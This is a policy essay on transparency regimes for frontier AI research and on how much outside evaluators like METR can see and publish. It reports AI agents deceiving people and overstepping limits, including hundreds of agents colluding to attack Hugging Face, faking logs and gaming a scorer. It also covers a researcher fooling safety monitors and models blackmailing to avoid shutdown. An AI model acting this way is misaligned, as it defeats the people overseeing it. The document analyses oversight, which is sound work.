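The plan compares total research transparency with three more restrictive regimes. Under filtered transparency, researchers, computers and auditors from the two governments would be inside a secure boundary. The auditors' redacted reports could leave once both governments approved them. The weights could go to inference data centres, and the researchers could go home. With light redaction, this regime would come close to total transparency.

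Algorithmic security would aim to protect algorithmic secrets as well. Researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could send no information out, because even a short report might contain pieces of the weights in coded form. The paper acknowledges that outsiders could not then meaningfully oversee the work and would have to trust the auditors inside.

A ban on large-scale AI research would leave no such work to oversee. The scenario includes one that lasts about six months in 2029.

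| Regime | Who could examine the safety case for new research? | New training runs? | Authors' guess at the share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People on the site, and others as far as redactions allow | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people confined to the site | Yes | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | No new research to examine | No | No new algorithms to leak |

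The authors call these percentages very rough and say they are not security experts. They based the estimates partly on the kinds of progress companies make. A new architecture, the overall design of a model, is easy to see in the code and to describe in words. A huge new dataset is much harder to move, and part of it would remain in the opaque database. This may be why they expect a third of the progress to stay secret even under total transparency. Under filtered transparency, they expect most leaks to come from researchers who remember what they learned.

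If the guesses are right, filtering would protect surprisingly few secrets. It would reduce leaks by about 30% compared with total transparency (from 67% to 47%), and the public could no longer examine the research properly. But the estimates don't account for how quickly secrets leak. They treat a method that a rival reads on the day of its discovery the same as one that a researcher describes to his government two years later. In a close race, that delay could matter more than the reduction in leaks. The paper calls for security experts to make forecasts that include timing.

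### What the public would gain

The paper's main argument for total transparency is that it would improve governments' decisions. Officials would have to judge which abilities are too dangerous and whether to allow a particular design, but the experts with the latest information now mostly work for the companies those officials would regulate.

Showing the research only to rivals and academics would help, but the government would have to choose the right experts. If the research were public, anyone could write a risk analysis. Courts could also examine the evidence when a company accused a regulator of punishing it for political reasons.

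Openness would also make it harder to build a secret loyalty into a model, for instance by training it to favour the company or government that controls it. A published training record would let people trace how the model got its goals. This matters more if AI systems come to do most of the economy's work, as the authors expect.

The paper also argues that openness would remove some of the reasons to race. Its example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want to keep the reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, but each company fears that a competitor will gain an advantage by abandoning readable text. With total transparency, a company would see a competitor's attempt immediately, and it could not keep the profits from its own because everybody would copy the method. With government audits alone, a company could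 still hope to profit, and might try to convince the auditors that neuralese was harmless. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said that they do not use such designs, according to Planned Obsolescence, but the public cannot check.

The argument about incentives may be too optimistic. A company that publishes a method can still earn money from being the first to use it, especially if it has more chips than its competitors. Companies have also often given valuable discoveries away. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and other companies built their businesses on it. Publication did not stop the search for better algorithms, and it probably sped up the field. The plan would also need direct limits on research into better algorithms.

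An essay in Planned Obsolescence supports total transparency for more practical reasons. It is probably by Ajeya Cotra, since The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) calls the newsletter hers. The essay argues that outside scientists would no longer have to know in advance which information would matter, whereas METR has had to justify its questions to companies one by one. The scientists could also discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day. Regulators could use simpler rules, because a company's competitors could immediately point out when it violated the spirit of a vague principle.

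### Can outsiders audit a model without its weights?

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that code and training data are much easier to audit than weights, which for now are mostly unreadable numbers. A user who suspected a model had a hidden agenda would therefore learn more from the published research than from a copy of the model.

A commenter disagreed, saying he would rather have the weights if he were doing the audit today, because researchers have more techniques that work on weights alone. One author then admitted that the original claim was somewhat misleading. Most of the training data would be in the opaque database, and outsiders could fully examine it only through AI systems. Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning is becoming a larger part of training. Auditors may not be able to tell from code and data whether a model rewarded for success has also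 learned to hide its reasoning.

So reading the records may not be enough, and the right to run experiments on campus could be more valuable. It would let people test how a model behaves without giving them its weights.

### Covert projects

Published algorithms would most obviously benefit a government that signed the agreement but kept a hidden data centre. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the authors' estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5% and reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The authors say they remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and that team members had different intuitions about them.

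Under the plan, regulators would restrict research into better algorithms so that there would be fewer new ones to leak. Companies would instead improve their models mainly by using more chips, which a hidden project could not easily get. Regulators would also encourage progress that is hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware.

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, compares the extra chips to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. The plan calls for destroying the new data centres if that happens. Countries could instead limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve, which *Additional research for Plan A* concedes would be easier to enforce.

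The public would also see a discovery before anyone decided whether to ban it. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results on continual learning, which lets a model learn new skills on the job. Researchers around the world notice immediately and start arguing about the risk. By the time governments agree to a ban, anyone running a covert project could have read the results. The scenario acknowledges that such a leak could not be undone.

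Esvelt proposed that biologists be open until their research becomes dangerous, but total transparency would continue past that point. A committee that approved experiments before they started might prevent some dangerous discoveries. However, it would have to recognise the danger from a proposal, and results often surprise even the scientists who produce them.

### Bostrom on openness and competition

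Open publication would help competitors too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and an AI system's goals was probably beneficial. He was more worried about openness in source code, science and possibly abilities, because it could bring competitors closer together just as the technology became most powerful. A developer with a long lead can delay a model for safety and still be ahead. If its competitors are only a few weeks behind, a safety measure that causes any delay might lose it the lead.

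Plan A is meant to avoid this by combining openness with an enforced slowdown. If every developer had to wait, none would lose the race by being careful. Without the slowdown, total transparency could produce the crowded race that Bostrom feared. The plan is therefore a poor argument for one company or country publishing all its methods on its own, unless Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already racing nearly as hard as they can.

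### The history of nuclear secrecy

Physicists made the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret, before governments took over. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. They refused because they wanted credit for their work. He then suggested that scientists submit their papers as usual, so that they could prove who had been first, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones. Some journals agreed.

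According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the American journal *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and tried harder to persuade Moscow. If an AI company suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, its competitors might also infer that the subject was worth pursuing.

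After World War II, American law made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified unless an official released them. This strained relations with Britain and did not stop the Soviet Union from building fission and fusion bombs within a few years, with help from wartime spies. The government also used secrecy against its critics. The FBI and a congressional committee pursued scientists who wanted civilian control of nuclear technology, and the scientists' lawyers often could not see information relevant to their cases. According to Issues in Science and Technology, excessive secrecy arguably accelerated the arms race, although some secrets deserved protection.

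Secrecy may have been useful even though the Soviet Union built a bomb. The spies helped because the secrets they stole were valuable, and nobody knows how much sooner the Soviet Union would have succeeded if the United States had published its designs. The same American law also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, which is much harder to acquire than a description of a bomb.

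Plan A similarly relies on guarding chips and weights while letting ideas spread. Better algorithms weaken the comparison, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Alexander warns that AI systems that now take a city-sized data centre to train might one day be trained on a university's computers. Controlling chips would therefore give less protection the longer ideas spread.

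### Misuse

One argument for opening the research and keeping the weights closed is that publishing research is safer in an important way. Someone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training with little computing power, whereas someone who has only the code must train a new model from scratch, which takes far more.

But people can already download capable models, and a published technique might make them much more dangerous without a new training run. The limit on outgoing data would also not stop dangerous text. If a stranger bought time on the campus and got a model to produce instructions for making a pathogen, the instructions could leave in a fraction of a second, and a copy would go into the public database.

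Somebody would therefore have to decide which experiments the public could run and which results should stay confidential. A steering committee would be suited to making those decisions, but these limits would make the campus less open than the word "total" suggests.

### Embarrassing research and lost profits

The authors concede that total transparency might encourage "safety theater". A company that tested its model for bad behaviour could not hide an embarrassing result, so it might not run the test. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see the result, so the company would have less reason to avoid testing. Outsiders could run some of the tests, but they would have to pay for them, and the company's own staff often know best where a model is likely to fail.

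Companies would also lose most of the commercial value of their secret methods. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who once worked for the UK government, calls this "forced IP diffusion". The authors agree that AI companies would make far less profit under their policies than in a race. They welcome the weaker incentive to find new algorithms, because people cannot forget an algorithm once it is discovered. They add that the companies would do better in the long run, since a race would probably kill everyone.

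The last point will convince only people who already accept the authors' forecast. The authors think their main disagreement with Krier is about whether AI systems much smarter than humans will arrive and cause explosive growth. If that doesn't happen, forcing companies to give up their most valuable property looks like an enormous cost with an uncertain benefit. But even people who expect superintelligence may doubt the plan's proposals, as one commenter did.

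### Who would decide, and who would be watched

The plan would let the public see a great deal, but it gives little detail on how governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes broader public knowledge of AI training but criticises this gap. In the 2031 episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about continual learning until the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone. In the scenario, countries generally ban practices that most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The agreement also lets each side destroy the other's computing capacity if it is willing to lose its own. The critic doubts either country would accept this risk without rules for settling smaller disputes.

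One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that the team had debated how much structure to include. He invited critics to propose something better, and said that openness combined with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. This is plausible, since governments that can see a dangerous experiment at least have a chance to object. But the 2031 episode ends well only if two leaders reach a sensible agreement in an angry telephone call, and neither the public nor outside researchers would have any formal part in it.

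The critic also worries about privacy. Monitoring devices would give governments physical access to what people asked AI systems to do, at a time when the authors expect almost all economic activity to depend on such systems. By the critic's account, the plan would allow unrecorded use on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, partly private use on up to 100 million, and use without such privacy on up to 100 billion. If the world used its full allowance, only about 0.1% of the computing power would offer any of this privacy. The author who replied said the plan could still work with much more private use.

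Another commenter doubted that governments would keep any privacy protections the plan promised, since powerful participants could agree to a version without them. The same reasoning applies to public access. The United States and China need to see each other's research to enforce the agreement, but neither needs the public to see it. They could build the campuses and install the monitoring devices but quietly leave out the public database.

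### Could it happen?

The equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

The obstacles are mostly political. Proponents of total transparency expect the leading companies and much of the executive branch of the US government to oppose it. They think China would agree because it is losing the race. A critic puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China's leaders would accept such intrusive inspections to close that gap. In reply, one proponent admitted that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States might then have more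 reason to want an agreement.

In the discussion of the response to Krier, one of its authors wrote that total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that stricter secrecy would be compatible with the plan. A commenter proposed that companies open some of their research and give some model weights to universities and independent researchers.

Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order". It would require forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up their intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors will most likely have to do instead. She is especially enthusiastic about placing assessors inside the companies, but warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

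## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and say?

Cotra expects the world to settle for a limited system in which outside auditors take the place of an informed public. That system already exists on a small scale. During 2026 METR, the non-profit she works for, tested the internal models of four companies, worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and moved six people into Anthropic's offices. The evaluators needed an invitation each time, and the companies kept some control over what was made public.

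### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information, such as how their employees used the models.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. That depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try something harmful, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

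METR measured agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they had to plan strategically, stay hidden or anticipate an opponent.

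METR's evidence of motive came largely from real incidents that companies had published or reported to it privately, or that it had seen in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything extreme to gain lasting power.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with only modest effort. But the researcher had planned these attempts in notes that the monitors did not read, whereas monitors can read a model's written reasoning. METR judged that monitors that also read the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current models would find it very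 hard to do the same.

This is reassuring only if models have to write their reasoning down. An evaluator with only the public products would have had to guess whether they do, but METR had information about the models' architecture and concluded from it that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it out.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one if the company had actively looked for it, or kept it running if the company had tried hard to shut it down. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

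The companies had some control over the evidence behind these conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. A company could keep an embarrassing fact out of print, and readers cannot directly check whether the missing evidence would have made the conclusions less favorable.

In May METR (2026) also published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where non-public evidence affected their conclusions. They published their original review alongside an updated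 one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and promised another update if the final changes affected their opinions. Readers can compare the two reviews to see how the reviewers' judgement developed, which is harder when a company and its auditor settle everything before publication.

METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model just before its release. Regular assessments still leave gaps. The Frontier Risk Report covered February and March, but OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

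### Inside OpenAI after the attack

On 29 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describe its terms and results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

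OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. OpenAI had an interest in a "yes", which would make the episode look less like a fault in its models. The answer was broadly "yes". The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be hacked in the way the instructions required, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

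The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repairs. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included the alert that staff misjudged on 27 June, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded to it. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They first worked from about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, a broader search produced almost 1,200, some of which they already had. They ended up with around 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

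Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise their report. If OpenAI had ended the work after two days, as it was entitled to, their account would have depended on a much smaller sample that the company had picked. They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

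They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tests, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail them for cheating. They broke in mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

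This changed the public account of the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that press reports had commonly described it as an attempt to steal the answers. A company that mistook the motive might protect its answer keys better without changing the conditions that had encouraged hundreds of agents to cooperate.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They found no case of it lying but could not rule that out. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in at least 7%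 of them agents had faked the record of some of their commands. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious trial of the technique.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the gaps they marked. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI's feedback on the draft also led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

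The investigators also held back because, they told Reuters, they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this risk shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though no contract clause required such caution. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but readers cannot know whether a team with a guaranteed right of entry would have written the report differently.

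OpenAI published its own report the same day, covering the events before and after the attack. In it, the company admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The investigators had not seen the report in advance, and their agreement did not let them check it. The public therefore had an outside account of the agents' actions, but only OpenAI's account of how the company itself had acted.

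A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American transport accidents, and suggested that the law require this after a sufficiently severe incident. METR also wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without the training data, investigators can describe what agents did, but it is much harder for them to find out why training produced agents that would do it.

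### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he called for slower progress in AI and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

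Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

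On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed a public letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the signatories' minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and an evaluator should never accept a reward that depends on its findings. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers had signed by October, and that the letter also calls for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

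Anthropic announced a second, more detailed arrangement on 15 October. METR's six employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

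The architecture exception could matter a great deal because METR's reassuring conclusion about monitoring in May depended on what it knew of the models' architecture. If Anthropic switched to neuralese, that would be among the first things an evaluator needed to know. Anthropic could say whether it had switched without revealing the rest of the design, but evaluators would be relying on a statement they could not check.

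METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is building.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

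SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. In mid-October, METR was the only organisation in the third tier, so people who describe Anthropic as open to evaluators are mostly describing its dealings with METR.

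OpenAI was further behind. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks.

### Who approves the findings?

The promises of editorial freedom soon conflicted with lawyers' ordinary concerns about trade secrets. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

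Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of a report. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

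The anonymous sources may have seen only part of the negotiations. But Reuters also saw a contract, of a type already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This supports the claim that companies have wanted such control, regardless of what they were asking for on a particular day in October.

Trade secrets are a harder problem than obstruction because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important to safety. A company that invents a cheaper way to train agents would keep it secret. If that method also makes agents more likely to cheat, an evaluator cannot fully explain the danger without describing the method. The evaluator could publish only the conclusion, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

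Anthropic's terms with METR handle publication better than OpenAI's terms in July did. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, whereas OpenAI could remove anything that was not public. Fixed categories make it harder for a company to read an unwelcome finding and then decide that it was confidential. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information. A regulator or journalist could use that statement to decide where to start asking questions.

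The right to approve what new evaluators publish is harder to justify. Anthropic says they need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. Newcomers do make mistakes, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found when they tested each other's models in 2025. But a company can correct a mistake by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without having the power to prevent publication.

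On 14 October, the day before its own deal became public, METR proposed terms for the whole industry. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication matters because a company that cannot block a report may still be able to make it useless by taking three months to check it for secrets.

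### Who pays, and who else may they work for?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund.

The arrangement with Accenture doesn't plainly breach the letter's conditions, which allow a fee that does not depend on the findings. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Even if Anthropic never pressured it, a report that frightened its clients away from AI could cost it far more than the value of one evaluation contract.

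David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both claims could be true, because someone can invest in Anthropic without being one of its executives. An evaluator could address such doubts by disclosing its donors' large holdings in AI companies.

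Funding, at least, is less scarce than it was. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff to examine companies that employ thousands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what happens to an evaluator's business after it publishes an unfavourable report. Even a well-funded non-profit has a reason to soften its criticism if the company can choose another evaluator next year.

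An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators' caution over the Hugging Face report supports her point, since OpenAI had paid them nothing. Pooled funding would keep evaluators from losing fees when they criticise a company, but only a right of entry would protect their access. Neither the state audit laws nor the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September has settled how far that right should extend.

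Companies also fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. Reuters reported discussions about letting a company's employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because evaluators will remember what they learn and can be hacked. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems.

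Barring individuals from working at two companies at once would be a fair compromise if their employer could still work with both. The Frontier Risk Report was useful partly because one team examined four companies by the same standards. If each company had its own exclusive evaluator, outsiders could not easily tell which company was the most dangerous. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

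Company observers would be more damaging, because an employee who wanted to tell METR about a suppressed warning would be unlikely to do it with a manager in the room.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators.

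Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied.

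OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publicly say what the further misconduct was.

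The published evidence does not settle who is right. An employer may have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, and an employee who works closely with outsiders can misjudge in good faith what he is allowed to tell them. But OpenAI's account is hard to test without details, and the researchers' complaint that they received none is consistent with what the company has said in public. thezvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Their reaction shows how little they trusted the company, but it isn't evidence about what the three did.

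The dispute affects other employees whoever is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with safety groups "could be next". The three published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to embedding assessors.

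Embedded evaluators depend on conversations with staff, because outsiders often don't know which internal documents to ask for. Employees will talk freely only if they know what they may say. Anthropic's staff know this fairly clearly, because they may treat METR's team as colleagues except on three listed subjects. An OpenAI employee who had heard only that three people lost their jobs over "sensitive information" would sensibly say as little as possible.

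### Models that recognise a test

Even with full access and freedom to publish, evaluators would still have unreliable tests. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, many of the studies relied on anecdotes and lacked a hypothesis or a control condition. The institute compared them to 1970s research that was too quick to conclude that chimpanzees could use sign language.

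In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately removed nearly every option except blackmail. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of blackmail under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would do it in an office.

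Models also tend to follow their rules more strictly when they recognise a test, so a good result may make them look safer than they are. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it. Anthropic found signs in about 13% of automated scenarios that the model knew the conversation wasn't natural, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. That figure comes from an old model and one company's scenarios. It counts only the cases in which the model showed that it had noticed, and a more capable model might notice more tests while mentioning fewer.

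Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the exact test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results get less reliable as researchers move from testing a single model to testing many agents together. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents together achieved things that one agent probably could not have done alone.

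These weaknesses are a reason to give evaluators access to models' real work. METR's Frontier Risk Report gave little weight to staged demonstrations and to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, and relied more on incidents that had happened inside companies. A model that behaves well in every test but switches off an alert during an ordinary coding job leaves evidence in the company's logs, which only insiders and embedded evaluators can read.

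Agents can also fake logs. The agents in July knew they were taking a test and put great effort into faking the records they thought a scorer would read. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and the investigators found the fakes easy to spot. More capable agents might produce more convincing fakes. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

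### What evaluators cannot stop

None of these arrangements gave outsiders a right to delay an experiment, set conditions on it or demand an answer from the people running it. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators worked, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports.

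Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. Like bank examiners, the evaluators have desks and computers inside the company, but they have much less power. Bank examiners work for a government regulator, which can order a bank to change what it does. If METR's six employees found that a test was unsafe, they could tell Anthropic's managers, and later the public.

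Publication can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a damning report from inside could frighten investors. But that pressure works slowly and comes after the event. METR warned in May that rogue deployments would soon become harder to stop, but no company was obliged to respond. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's agents started the message board from which they organised the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so the attack was not quite what METR had described.

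An evaluator embedded at OpenAI that June and free to talk to several teams might have done better than its staff, by putting the May and June warnings together and urging the company to stop the test. But stopping it would have required managers to reverse the decision they had just made to let it continue. The evaluator could have published an objection if they refused, though it might have come too late. The attack began two weeks after the June alert, and the report on the attack took about four weeks from the agreement to publication.

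A reasonable argument against giving evaluators a veto is that an evaluator who approves an experiment shares responsibility for it, and may later be reluctant to find fault with it. Anthropic makes the related point that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. METR's staff also have no mandate from anyone who would bear the risk, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight of AI. But if evaluators only observe and report, somebody else has to be able to act on what they find. At both companies in 2026, the people whose work the evaluators examined still decided whether to continue.

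## What power did companies' own advisory panels have?

Embedded evaluators can report on a company but cannot stop its work. Technology companies have also set up advisory panels, and a few gave their panels formal power over certain decisions. These panels resemble steering committees more closely because their members were supposed to influence what the company did. Most dealt with products or online posts, so their record is only indirect evidence of how well a committee would govern hazardous AI research.

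### Advisers at Google and DeepMind

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019) reports that Google picked the eight members, who would have met four times that year and made recommendations. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March. Two days later thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the employees objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration.

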